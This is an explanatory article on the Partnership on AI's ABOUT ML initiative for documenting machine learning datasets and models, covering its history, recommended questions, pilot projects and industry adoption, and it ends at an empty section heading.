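# ABOUT ML: the Partnership on AI's initiative on documenting machine learning systems

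## What is ABOUT ML, who built it and how was it meant to work?

ABOUT ML is a project to make written documentation a routine part of building machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. The name stands for Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles. The Partnership on AI (2019), a nonprofit coalition, announced it on 25 April 2019. Several research groups had already proposed ways of documenting a dataset or a model. ABOUT ML was meant to merge these proposals into shared guidance and test it in real organisations, in the hope that whatever worked would become normal practice across the industry.

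Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's DeepMind launched the Partnership on AI (PAI) in New York on 28 September 2016, according to Google DeepMind (2016). Those companies and Apple initially funded it with multi-year grants, though PAI also counts civil society organisations and academic institutions among its founders. PAI had more than 90 member organisations, which it calls Partners, when ABOUT ML began. By July 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) reported more than 150, including universities, broadcasters and civil liberties groups. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). PAI publishes recommendations, and its Partners decide whether to follow them.

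### Why outsiders depend on what developers write down

An engineer can, in principle, read an ordinary program's code to find the rule that made it refuse a loan. Training a machine learning model produces no such rule, only a large set of numbers adjusted until the model's outputs fit the examples it was given. The code that uses those numbers may look much the same whether the model scores borrowers or sorts photographs, so an auditor can learn very little from it about which borrowers the model tends to get wrong. Those errors depend on the training data, and the developers' tests are usually the best evidence of them. The bank that buys the model, the auditor who checks it and the applicant it turns down therefore all rely on what the developers recorded and chose to share.

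Deborah Raji and Jingying Yang, two of the PAI staff who built the project, made the case for it in a short paper, *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019). They argued that when developers leave details unstated, other people can unknowingly misuse a system and struggle to hold anyone responsible for the results. They pointed out that organisations already agreed on transparency as a principle, since 47 of 50 published statements of AI principles in one collection mentioned it. But nobody had settled which facts a developer should disclose, so each team had to work out what transparency meant for its own product.

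Documentation appealed partly because it seemed easy to adopt. Raji and Yang described it as simpler and more accessible than the technical methods for making models fairer, and as something teams could fit into their existing work. This argument had not yet been tested, and they conceded that transparency has known limits as a way of earning trust. Companies would also have security and intellectual property to protect.

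Raji and Yang distinguished documentation as an artifact, the finished document that somebody reads, from documentation as a process, the steps that people in an organisation follow to produce it. They thought the process was valuable in its own right, because a team that has to write down a system's risks at every stage has to think about them, and an employee who can see what a project is for has a chance to object. All of ABOUT ML's later work draws on this distinction.

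### The formats that already existed

ABOUT ML took most of its material from five earlier proposals. Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet is a structured set of answers about why and how somebody made a dataset, what it contains and how people should use it. Raji and Yang trace the idea to the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of specifications. The dataset nutrition label, by Sarah Holland and four colleagues, also describes a dataset, but it is modeled on food labels and uses symbols and charts instead of long prose.

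Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements cover only the collections of text or speech used in language software, and record, among other things, whose language the collection contains. Model cards, by Margaret (Meg) Mitchell and eight colleagues, describe the trained model rather than the data. They cover its intended uses, its limits, and its test results, including separate results for different groups of people. Raji and Yang name no outside industry as the source of either format.

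IBM's FactSheets have the widest scope because they document a whole AI service, which may combine several models. IBM modeled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a given standard.

These formats differed in length, from a model card that could fit on one page to a datasheet that could run past ten. Raji and Yang found that nearly all of them included questions about the origin of the data, so a company documenting a language model in 2019 might reasonably have used three of the five and answered the same question about its data three times. They also found that intended use came up repeatedly. Recording it lets a team check later whether it has kept to its original aims.

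### The founders and the committee

Most of the people who asked PAI to merge the formats had helped write them. According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, Hanna Wallach, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Mitchell and Gebru held a series of meetings around 2018 and 2019. Wallach and Wortman Vaughan had worked on datasheets, Mitchell on model cards and Gebru on both. Wallach and Mitchell then took the idea to PAI. Francesca Rossi and Kush Varshney of IBM brought a similar proposal; Varshney had helped write the FactSheets paper. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft pressed for a single programme to combine these efforts. Rossi and Horvitz had also helped found PAI.

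Yang led the programme. Raji, then a PAI fellow and another of the model card authors, edited version 0 of the guidance with Alice Xiang, who headed PAI's research on fairness, transparency and accountability.

This background probably made a merger easier, since the people who had created competing formats were asking for one. It also meant that the project began with people who write documentation and few who would need to read it. Raji and Yang acknowledged this gap, writing that civil rights organisations and government representatives had seldom taken part in the earlier research, although both have specific expectations of transparency and an interest in auditing. There was no record of what people affected by these systems would want a document to contain. And because the corporate contributions had come mostly from large multinationals, nobody knew much about what a smaller company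 with fewer engineers could manage.

ABOUT ML had a Steering Committee of about 30 people, drawn from PAI's Partners. PAI's project page later listed 35 "advisors", described in nearly the same words, and that list is the best available evidence of who took part. According to the affiliations PAI gave, 15 of the 35 worked for companies: Apple, AT&T, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intuit, McKinsey and its analytics firm QuantumBlack, Microsoft, Samsung and Sony. Most of the others came from universities and from civil society groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and PolicyLink, which works on racial and economic equity. None of the 35 came from a government agency. The committee therefore filled one of the gaps that Raji and Yang had named but left another open.

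A later Steering Committee was much smaller. Its five members were Michael Hind and Varshney from IBM, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan from Microsoft, and Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. All five worked in industry and had helped to write datasheets, model cards or FactSheets. The advisers still included people from civil society and universities.

### How a draft was to become a release

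The Partnership on AI (PAI) modeled its procedure on that of internet standards bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publish a draft, let anyone propose changes, revise it and repeat. PAI's version 0, *Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles*, includes the schedule for the first round.

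Anyone could first propose changes to the draft or argue about it in an online forum. PAI would then close the text for two to four weeks before each committee meeting, so that nobody commented on a version about to change. In the first round, the closing date was 14 September 2019 and the meeting was set for 28 September. The committee would go through the comments in a batch, guide the revision and vote on whether to release it. PAI expected one to three such meetings a year.

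Approval required "rough consensus", a term from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). There, the chair of a working group judges whether the members broadly agree and whether they have properly dealt with the remaining objections. A single opponent cannot block a decision, but a bare majority should not push one through while ignoring a serious objection. This was a sensible choice for a committee that included both large technology companies and some of their critics, because requiring unanimity might have prevented it from approving anything.

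Major releases had one more step, which was PAI's main answer to the problem of missing voices. The step was Diverse Voices, a method that the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington had developed for getting comments on a policy text from people who are affected by it but seldom consulted. Facilitators take a nearly finished draft to small panels of "experiential experts", people who live in the circumstances in question or work closely with those who do. The last edits before publication were to be based on the panelists' comments.

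The lab ran three panels for ABOUT ML in late 2019, with 15 people in all. Their make-up appears in the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, the project's main publication:

| Panel | Whom the lab counted | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lay users | People who use machine learning at work, or might, without technical expertise in it | 3: a rideshare driver, a medical student and an office administrator |
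| Low-income communities | People with household income below twice the US federal poverty threshold, and those who serve them | 7: five members of such communities and two people who worked with them |
| Procurement | People involved in acquiring technology for an organisation | 5: three from the public sector and two with nonprofit experience |

Members of the procurement panel were to spend one or two hours reading the draft, two hours in a meeting, and another hour or two checking the revised text, for an honorarium of $200, according to an invitation reproduced in the Partnership on AI's *Appendix B*. The organisers asked them to look for weaknesses and errors, to say what they wished the document said, and to bring stories to illustrate their points. The lab then gave PAI a transcribed and summarised version of the discussion.

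The Partnership on AI credits a Diverse Voices panel with suggesting at least one visible change, the coloured boxes in the Reference Document that explain technical concepts in plain language. Otherwise, the panellists' influence was probably modest. Fifteen people can find faults in a text, but they cannot represent everyone affected by machine learning, and the method is not presented as a way to do so. They had some power over the wording because they had the last edit, but researchers and committee members had already settled what the document was about.

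Version 1 was due in early 2020, but PAI released it in 2021, after the committee reconvened on 13 April to prepare it.

### The plan: inside the company first

PAI divided the work into phases. Version 0 listed eight, and the 2021 text added a phase 0 for the machinery of consultation:

- Phase 0: set up public comment, the Steering Committee and the Diverse Voices panels.
- Phase 1: understand the latest research.
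- Phase 2: understand current practice.
- Phase 3: combine the two into pilots that organisations can test.
- Phase 4: run the pilots with Partners and other organisations.
- Phase 5: collect data from them.
- Phase 6: revise the pilots in light of new research and practice.
- Phase 7: promote a practice to "best practice" once there is enough evidence for it.
- Phase 8: spread the effective practices until they become industry norms.

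In 2019 PAI placed itself in phase 1. Two years later it had roughly reached phase 2 and was designing pilots. The order of the phases commits PAI to gathering evidence before it endorses a practice. At the launch PAI said that recommendations would become best practices only once a large body of evidence showed they worked, which would take time. Until then it was offering suggestions that teams could adapt to get a head start, not a fixed list of requirements.

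ABOUT ML had three subgoals alongside its phases, and the Steering Committee recommended taking them in order: internal accountability, then external accountability, then adoption across the industry. Accountability here means "the answerability of actors for outcomes", a definition PAI took from earlier research on algorithms. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource* separates the first two subgoals by audience. Internal accountability is between the people who develop, deploy and build on a system. External accountability is owed to customers, civil society organisations, policymakers, and people who never use the system but are affected by it.

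The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* gives practical reasons for starting inside the company, even though outsiders are the ones who cannot see in. The facts that belong in a document are spread among those who gathered the data, those who tested the model and those who maintain it after release. Collecting them takes software tools, staff who are willing to change how they work, executives who provide money and a mandate, and coordination between product, legal, compliance and policy teams. Without these, a company has little reliable information to publish. Once it has built them for its own purposes, it can adapt the questions for outside readers and extend its internal review to decide what to release.

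PAI therefore aimed the Reference Document at "individual champions", employees at any level who might persuade their organisation to start. Advocacy groups and government agencies become the main audience only in the second stage, when they and the companies are supposed to work out together what outsiders need to know.

The argument about infrastructure is a good one, but a company could achieve the first subgoal and stop there, and PAI could only try to persuade it to continue. The company itself gets much of the benefit of the first subgoal, through better communication between teams and better oversight of its own systems. The second subgoal exposes it to criticism, and PAI accepted that the contents of external documents would depend partly on what organisations were willing to share.

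For the third subgoal, PAI counted on its Partner companies to lead and the rest of the industry to follow. Through these Partners, it had direct contact with Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, IBM and OpenAI. Anthropic, now a leading developer, is not on PAI's 2025 list of Partners.

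## What did it publish, and what does it ask developers to record?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has issued two versions of ABOUT ML's main publication, a long document of advice and sample questions. Version 0 came out in July 2019. According to PAI, it had five chapters, a primer on how people build machine learning systems, and an appendix of questions from research papers. PAI drew the recommendations from the research literature and hoped the draft would start a wider discussion.

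The Partnership on AI published Version 1, the Reference Document, around the middle of 2021. It incorporated public comments, the views of the Diverse Voices panels, and the results of a working session with its Partners on what helps or hinders documentation inside an organisation. The outline of the recommendations barely changed. Compared with the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Draft Chapter 2* (2021), a later copy of the 2019 text, the Reference Document uses "processing" instead of "cleaning" and adds a heading for judgement calls.

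PAI also built an online library around the Reference Document, with reading plans for different kinds of readers. The plans direct developers to Section 3, which contains the recommendations, and external auditors to the appendix of questions. PAI's *ABOUT ML Process Guide*, an undated web page, sorts many of the same questions into four phases, from designing a system to maintaining it.

The library was also meant to hold a Playbook. In 2021 the Partnership on AI's *Operationalizing AI Ethics Through Documentation* described it as a collection of templates, specifications and guides for particular readers, such as developers, buyers and policymakers. PAI planned to start releasing items later that year and to package some of them for organisations to test. Surya Karunagaran, a PAI research fellow, was to study which layouts worked for which readers. But in September 2026 PAI's library page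 still described the templates as forthcoming, so the Playbook probably never appeared, at least under that name. The Process Guide is the closest substitute. Teams using ABOUT ML therefore get plenty of questions but still have to choose among them and design their own form.

### What the artifact and the process are for

PAI planned to produce separate resources for the documentation artifact and the documentation process. According to PAI's *Bridging AI Principles to Practice with ABOUT ML*, designing the artifact means deciding which questions suit which kind of system and how to present the answers to developers, customers and regulators. Designing the process means deciding when a team answers the questions, who checks the answers, and how the organisation rewards people for doing the work. The artifact is supposed to inform its readers, and the process is supposed to help the team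 catch problems early enough to fix them.

PAI gives the example of asking whether people have consented to the use of their data. A team that asks this before collecting any data can still arrange to get consent. If it asks only after training and testing a model, it can still prevent misuse of the data, but its options are different and probably more expensive.

The process also affects accuracy. The Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* describes a team that documents a system as keeping no logs, unaware that another team upstream is logging. An internal review before publication could catch the mistake.

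Another reason PAI stressed the process is that a company could hide an important fact by disclosing many minor ones. In *3.4.2 Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*, PAI responds to this danger by treating the artifact as a by-product of careful thought about a system's effects. That may help people inside the company, but it does much less for outsiders, who see only the artifact and cannot tell how much thought went into it.

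### What to record about a dataset

Section 3 has eight headings for datasets. The questions below paraphrase some of the questions in the Partnership on AI's *Preliminary Synthesized Documentation Suggestions* and the parts that follow it. Most come from datasheets.

| Heading | Sample questions |
| --- | --- |
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? Who paid for it? |
| Collection | How did you choose the sample? Who gathered the data, and how did you pay them? |
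| Processing | What did you filter out, and why? What instructions did you give the people who labelled the data? |
| Composition | What does each record contain? Do you know of any errors or duplicates? |
| Judgement calls | No sample questions. The team explains its major choices, such as whom to include and where to set a threshold. |
| Use | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? Does the consent that people gave limit its use? |
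| Distribution | How will others get the dataset, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Will you update the dataset? When does it expire? |

Under most headings, PAI also explains why the answers are useful and how they might harm the organisation. For instance, a record of the dataset's purpose could reveal business strategy.

The Partnership on AI's *3.4.1.2 Data Curation* uses arrest records as an example for data collection. Police disproportionately target some minority communities for arrest, so a dataset of arrests overrepresents those communities even if their crime rates are similar to everyone else's. Users can allow for this if they have a record of how the data came about, but an opponent in a lawsuit might be able to obtain that record too. PAI calls for more research on this legal risk.

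Some choices made during processing are hard to undo. If a dataset records sex only as male or female, nobody can later use it to find out how a model treats non-binary people. PAI therefore suggests recording how many people labelled the data and something about their backgrounds, although this can intrude on the labellers' privacy.

Judgement calls are the hardest part to standardise. PAI accepts that recording every decision would take too much work, so it asks teams to record the major ones, and to identify these partly by how far they depart from the norms of their field. Under this test, a questionable choice could go unrecorded if everyone in the field makes it.

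The Partnership on AI's (PAI's) advice on distributing and maintaining datasets involves a conflict between privacy and research. If users must log in to reach a dataset, its owner can delete a person's data in one place when that person withdraws consent. Deletion is much harder once other people have downloaded copies. The owner could make old versions expire, but researchers could then no longer compare how systems perform on old and new data. PAI lets the owner decide whether old versions should expire.

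### What to record about a model

The model questions come mainly from FactSheets and model cards, and PAI sorts them under five headings:

- **Specification:** What is the model for? Who should use it, and which uses fall outside its scope?
- **Training:** What data did you train it on? What type of algorithm did you use?
- **Evaluation:** Which datasets did you test it on, how, and with what results? Do you know of any bias or safety risk?
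- **Integration:** How well should it work on data unlike the data you tested? Did you check whether an attacker could fool it with specially designed inputs?
- **Maintenance:** When did you last update it? Does it detect and correct bias?

PAI also suggests attaching a separate datasheet for every dataset used in training. The training details are partly meant to help with debugging. If a model is right 94% of the time on its training data and 87% on test data, an evaluator who knows the original settings can check whether different settings explain the gap, and the datasheets help rule out a change in the data.

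The question about training data has a large exception, which PAI adopted from model cards. A full answer "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case the team can give minimal information, such as how the data are distributed across various factors. A company that wants to keep its data secret can therefore answer the question without revealing much.

The sample questions also leave out some of the most practical advice in the document. In the text on maintenance, PAI recommends recording who is responsible for updates, what happens if that person leaves, whether users can still reach older versions, and how long the model should remain fit for use, but the two maintenance questions cover none of this. The text on integration covers how the errors of several connected models can combine, but no sample question does.

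PAI limited this advice to models built on fixed data. It considered the guidelines less applicable to models that keep learning from a stream of new data.

### Suggestions, with no fixed standard

PAI presents these as preliminary suggestions, and teams can decide which to prioritise. It sets no minimum number of answers or passing grade, so an organisation cannot properly claim to comply with ABOUT ML. PAI expects documents to vary with their readers. An engineer who will modify a model needs technical detail, while a single page may suit a consumer better. A policymaker auditing a system that makes high-stakes decisions would need more than that page. PAI also warns against documents that, like terms of service, become so cumbersome that they protect only the company that wrote them.

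Flexibility makes the guidance easier to adopt but makes two companies' documents harder to compare. A common list of questions would have helped, but the appendix does not supply one. The Partnership on AI's *Compiled List of Documentation Questions* presents the earlier formats one after another: 12 sample questions from FactSheets, more than 50 from datasheets, the headings of a model card, three items from the dataset nutrition label, and the categories of data statements, such as the age and native language of the speakers. A sixth entry, for a 2009 privacy label, has only a citation. PAI calls the list incomplete and writes that it "may" produce a combined one in the future. PAI merged the formats under the headings of Section 3, but its full list of questions still has the overlaps that the project was meant to remove.

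### An invented example: a model that predicts loan defaults

Suppose that a lender builds a model to predict which applicants will default, meaning that they will fail to repay their loans. This lender and its figures are invented. It tests the model on 10,000 past applicants whose outcomes it already knows. The model is right for 93% of the 9,000 applicants with long credit histories and for 75% of the 1,000 with short ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore

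(0.93 × 9,000 + 0.75 × 1,000) / 10,000 = (8,370 + 750) / 10,000 = 91.2%.

A few entries in its documentation might read:

- **Motivation:** The credit team built the dataset from our past personal loans in order to predict default.
- **Processing:** We left out everyone we had refused, because we do not know whether they would have repaid.
- **Judgement call:** We count a credit history as short if it covers less than three years. We chose this cut-off ourselves.
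- **Intended use:** The model helps a loan officer reach a decision. Nobody should use it to refuse applicants with short histories automatically.
- **Evaluation:** Long histories: 93% correct, 630 errors. Short histories: 75% correct, 250 errors.
- **Maintenance:** The credit team repeats the test every six months and reports each group separately.

Someone who saw only the overall accuracy of 91.2% would not know that the model is wrong about one in four applicants with short histories, compared with one in 14 of the others. People with short histories make up 10% of the applicants but account for 28% of the errors (250 of 880). Because the group is small, a fall in its accuracy from 75% to 65% would lower the overall figure only to 90.2%.

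The overall figure would also mislead a second lender considering buying the model. If half of that lender's applicants had short histories, and the accuracy for each group stayed the same, the model would be right only 84% of the time.

The PAI guidance on evaluation recommends this kind of breakdown for both accuracy and false positive rate. The false positive rate matters here because accuracy does not distinguish between wrongly predicting a default and wrongly predicting repayment. In the first case, an applicant may lose a loan they would have repaid, while in the second, the lender loses money. The six entries above do not show which mistake is more common among people with short histories.

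The sample questions include no instruction to look at credit history in particular, so a team that compared only men with women could answer every evaluation question and never notice the problem. The questions are most useful when someone on the team already suspects where the model might fail.

PAI points out that a company that states such limits clearly may also gain some protection from liability if a customer ignores them, which gives the lender an incentive to disclose them.

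### The turn to foundation models

The loan model has one purpose, which its developers know in advance. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, on which other companies build many products, so its developer cannot list or test every use beforehand. In October 2023 the Partnership on AI (2023) released for public comment separate advice for such models, the Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment.

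ABOUT ML joined that work the following year. In June 2024, Albert Tanjaya announced in *Documentation for Better Transparency*, PAI's summary of its three pilots, that the next phase would advance the Guidance. PAI would study how far documentation of foundation models had come, identify practices organisations shared, and develop a documentation template.

Since then, the work has mostly been policy analysis and progress reports. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024* records its first policy report, which recommends ways to make different governments' rules more compatible. The Partnership also examined whether the documentation requirements in leading policy frameworks are compatible, since a developer may otherwise have to describe the same model in several ways.

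In 2025 came the Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, which drew on more than 30 stakeholders and collected over 70 examples of how organisations record the effects of their models. It recommended four practices:

- sharing information about how people use a model
- enabling and sharing research on its effects on society
- reporting incidents and violations of the provider's policies
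- sharing feedback from users

PAI then measured how well companies were doing. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), by Tanjaya and Jacob Pratt, covers 13 model providers and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the PAI report divides the four practices into 19 processes, and the providers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

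PAI found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field had made limited progress on reporting incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. PAI's summary page rates the rest of the field's progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but it still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

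Section 3 of the Reference Document mostly covers what a team knows while building a system, including where the data came from and how the model performed in tests. The four newer practices cover what happens after release. That focus suits general-purpose models, whose uses emerge only once people have them, but it leaves out the origin of the training data, which was central to ABOUT ML from the start. PAI is also now assessing named companies on what they disclose publicly, whereas it wrote the Reference Document mainly for people inside organisations.

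### Is ABOUT ML still active?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) does not appear to have formally closed or renamed ABOUT ML. In August 2026 the project page still described it as "ongoing", but also gave designing pilots as the goal for 2021. That month, the site menu on the page for PAI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* workstream did not list ABOUT ML among the organisation's research areas. None of the 20 titles from September 2025 to October 2026 in PAI's *Resource Library* includes the name.

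ABOUT ML is probably dormant under its own name. PAI seems to have stopped developing the general guidance for ordinary datasets and models, but work on documentation continues in the foundation model reports. Tanjaya has worked on both ABOUT ML and those reports.

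## What happened when organisations tried it, and did companies adopt it?

By 2021 PAI had a long document of advice but little evidence of how organisations would cope with it. Its researchers interviewed people who were already documenting machine learning systems and then worked directly with three organisations.

### What practitioners told PAI

In *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, PAI researchers Chang and Custis (2022) report on interviews with 24 practitioners. Twelve worked for companies that provide AI platforms, eight for large technology corporations and four for consulting firms. Most were data scientists or engineers. Fourteen lived in the United States and the rest in ten other countries.

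Chang and Custis used a convenience sample, contacting documentation experts, advertising on social media, and accepting only people whose current work involved documentation. The interviews therefore cannot show how common documentation is, and they leave out teams that never started documenting their systems. But most earlier research had looked at large multinationals, so the smaller companies in this sample are a useful addition.

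Lack of motivation was one of the most common complaints. When no regulator or customer demanded documentation, companies put other work first. The chief technology officer of one start-up could not justify a risk manager to a board that would rather hire another data scientist. Engineers had little incentive either, because documentation did not help them get promoted. Many practitioners could not see what a model card's questions about harm had to do with their work.

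Those who did want to document their systems had trouble finding the facts. One data scientist had to write new code to answer each question about a dataset, then copy the results by hand. Information about a single feature might be spread among several colleagues. At large companies, the person who understood a model had often changed teams or left.

Interviewees also struggled to decide what to include, since a long document might go unread and a short one might leave out a model's limits. Only nine of the 24 used public templates such as model cards or FactSheets, and the share among all AI practitioners is probably lower, since everyone in this sample worked on documentation. One participant shortened a template because it had too many questions, some of them hard to answer. Several found it especially difficult to predict how people might misuse a system or what effects it might have.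 A team that shortens a template for convenience could easily cut the questions about misuse and effects, which matter most to outsiders.

Chang and Custis collected remedies from the same interviews:

- **Motivation:** Train staff in responsible AI and show them what they gain. One engineer said that looking back at records of earlier work saved a lot of time.
- **Workflow:** Require a document before launch, or make it a project deliverable. Keep rough notes during development and tidy them up at the end of each stage.
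- **Content:** Share the writing. Product managers can supply the structure, business analysts can check that non-technical readers will follow it, and technical writers can polish the text. Then ask readers what is missing.

A launch requirement looks like the strongest of these remedies because it does not depend on every engineer valuing documentation, though a hurried team could still fill in the form badly. Chang and Custis did not measure whether any of the remedies produced better documents, but they planned to test some later.

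Organisations outside this sample probably face similar difficulties. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), which draws on a wider body of research, also concludes that practical challenges often prevent organisations from getting the benefits of documentation. It highlights the need to decide how detailed the documentation should be and how much of the work to automate.

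### Biologit: plenty of documents, but for whom?

PAI's first pilot was with Biologit, an Irish start-up whose software collects drug safety information from medical journal articles. Biologit had already written extensive documentation, using ABOUT ML's resources among other guides. According to PAI's *Improving Documentation in Practice*, the team followed the guidelines meticulously but still had many questions about what it was documenting, why and for whom.

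PAI staff and the Biologit team met online every two weeks to review the documents and consider who would use them. Participants kept a weekly diary and completed three surveys. They identified three things to improve: a shared understanding of why the company needed documentation, a clearer idea of who would read it, and better coordination between colleagues. According to Tanjaya, one participant told PAI that nothing in the company's procedures triggered a documentation update, so people often wrote documents long after a release.

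Biologit then wrote a specification of what it would document, how, and for which readers. Bruno Ohana, its chief technology officer, told a PAI meeting in 2022 that the documents were becoming "more targeted and more relevant". This is the clearest account of changed practice from any of the pilots, but it comes from a company executive speaking at PAI's own event.

The pilot also exposed a weakness in the guidance. ABOUT ML has many questions, and Biologit could not choose well among them until it knew who would read the answers.

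### OCHA: when the people who know the facts leave some out

The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) used its pilot to examine how it reviews other organisations' models. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data runs a voluntary peer review for models that predict humanitarian crises. The Danish Refugee Council is one of its clients.

A client that submits a model fills in a model card. A moderator at the centre then finds volunteer experts to assess the model's technical quality and ethical risks. The moderator and reviewers prepare a report, but the client does not have to act on it.

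Over four workshops, the OCHA team and PAI mapped what clients, reviewers and moderators wanted from this process and the obstacles they faced. According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), moderators saw a risk that clients would leave out of a model card facts that reflected badly on them. Clients might fear bad publicity or having their model judged "unethical", and a flattering account could help them attract funding. The team considered it part of the moderator's job to press for the missing information.

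This is a serious problem for documentation generally, because OCHA's process has more safeguards than most. A moderator can question the client, and experts examine the answers. Someone who reads a model card on a company's website usually has neither. But the pilot did not measure how often clients omitted anything, and much of the mapping was the team's ideas about what other people might feel.

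The team considered reviewing models earlier, when clients could change them more easily. It also discussed a one-page introduction, a lighter process, and a public archive of past reviews. When PAI asked whether the pilot had helped the organisation achieve its goals, one participant answered "Not yet" but called it a good starting point. Another said the team still had to put its new insights into practice, and in a third comment, a participant asked for more tangible action.

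### Intuit: one well-documented model in a large company

PAI's only trial in a large company was at Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software. Tanjaya's *ABOUT ML in Practice* describes five workshops held there in the spring and summer of 2023. The four employees who took part were one person from the responsible AI and legal team, one model developer, and two people from a team that builds tools for data scientists and engineers. They examined a single model, an in-house "confidence model" for ID fields in tax documents.

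The team behind that model had high standards, but its records were spread across task-tracking tickets, chat messages, shared documents and code repositories. Practice varied elsewhere in Intuit, where each team leader decided what to record. Information about older models and datasets was harder to trace. This caused trouble when, for example, a legal team needed facts about a model.

PAI recommended that Intuit set a minimum standard for all teams and use the questions in Section 3 of the Reference Document to find gaps. It also encouraged Intuit to consider more kinds of readers, including customers and auditors, and to look beyond legal risk to the social harms a model might cause. By the end, participants had a high-level outline of their ideal model card but had not yet tried it out across the company.

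Intuit had also wanted to learn how documentation could help it comply with rules and manage risk, but PAI ruled this outside the pilot's scope. The omission was significant because Chang and Custis had found that companies lacked motivation to document when no regulation or business requirement forced them to. Intuit works in a heavily regulated industry, so the pilot could have shown whether a legal motive makes a difference.

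### What the three pilots had in common

In all three pilots, PAI asked participants which of nine common difficulties they faced, and had them rate four kinds of cost. Tanjaya compared the answers:

| Pilot | Difficulties participants chose most often | Costs they rated high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologit | Upkeep, unclear readership, making technical information less technical | Time and effort |
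| OCHA | Upkeep, unclear readership, making technical information less technical | Time and effort |
| Intuit | Upkeep, tracking down information, fitting in with existing tools | Time |

Participants in every pilot rated the financial cost low or very low. But they were answering as employees, and the survey's example of a financial cost was new software. Employers also pay for the hours staff spend writing documentation, an indirect expense that Tanjaya acknowledges.

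PAI had expected some of these results. *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation*, part of its Reference Document, lists time and cooperation between teams as challenges, along with privacy, trade secrets and security. It has no separate entry for keeping documents up to date, the one difficulty common to all three pilots. That difficulty is probably the most useful thing PAI learned from the pilots, because a model card that was accurate at launch can mislead people after the model changes.

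The evidence is thin, however. OCHA's survey had three respondents before the pilot and four midway through. The proportion who said that documentation helped them consider fairness and bias fell from 67% to 50%, but that was two people both times.

PAI also had no comparison group, so any improvement in a team's documents might have come from setting aside several meetings to discuss them rather than from ABOUT ML. The surveys asked participants for their opinions of documentation, but nobody tested whether readers understood a system better afterwards, made better decisions about it, or suffered less harm from it. Three small pilots are far less evidence than PAI wanted before calling a practice "best".

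### What member companies publish

None of the large technology companies that founded PAI hosted a pilot, so any sign that they adopted ABOUT ML has to come from their own documents. Many of them publish the kind of documentation it recommends. Google has issued model cards for its Gemini models, and Meta has issued them for its Llama models. Microsoft has published "transparency notes" about its AI services, and IBM built FactSheets into its software for managing AI models. OpenAI publishes system cards, which are longer reports on a major model's abilities, tests and safety measures.

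Companies do not always publish model cards or system cards on time, or at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

It is hard to give ABOUT ML much credit for the documents that companies publish, because Google, Microsoft and IBM might well have published much the same ones without it. Staff at all three had helped devise the main formats before the project began, and in 2019 Raji and Yang already cited the companies' engineering practice as evidence of a shift towards documentation. When Google Cloud introduced model cards to its customers, starting with examples for two image-recognition features, it presented them as a way to follow Google's own AI Principles.

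The clearest acknowledgement from a member company is in a 2022 paper by Meta staff. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues) cites ABOUT ML and repeats its argument that documentation is both an artifact and a process. The paper shows that researchers at Meta knew about the project, but not that Meta's product teams followed ABOUT ML's advice.

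Adkins and colleagues also point out that the formats ABOUT ML merged (datasheets, model cards and FactSheets) describe a system but don't give engineers the instructions they often need to fix it. In software that detects objects in photographs, for example, a common default setting can create blind spots for small objects. A model card might report the poor results without explaining how to improve them. They propose "method cards" that would explain such problems and suggest remedies. They compare model cards to the manual that comes with a car, and method cards to a repair manual. Method cards might give engineers the personal benefit that Chang and Custis found lacking, though outsiders would get less from them.

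Intuit says on its responsible AI page that it works with PAI to develop best practices, but this is not evidence that the pilot changed how Intuit documents its models.

PAI itself has made only modest claims about the state of the industry. At a webinar in November 2021, someone asked whether any organisation was doing an exemplary job of documentation. PAI listed formats, including model cards and FactSheets, but did not single out any company for how well it used them (Partnership on AI, *ABOUT ML, The Value of ML Documentation Webinar*, 2021). About three years later, the Partnership on AI's *Transparency Through Documentation* called industry practice "inconsistent, incomplete" and lacking in standardisation, which was the problem ABOUT ML had set out to solve in 2019.

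The Partnership on AI (PAI) was still working on AI documentation in 2026, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). PAI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) supports a common template with separate "profiles" for sectors such as finance and healthcare. Every company would fill in the same basic fields, and each sector could specify how they apply to its systems. This might make documents easier to compare than ABOUT ML's optional questions do. PAI also called for trials with companies outside the technology sector.

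### Access Now's resignation

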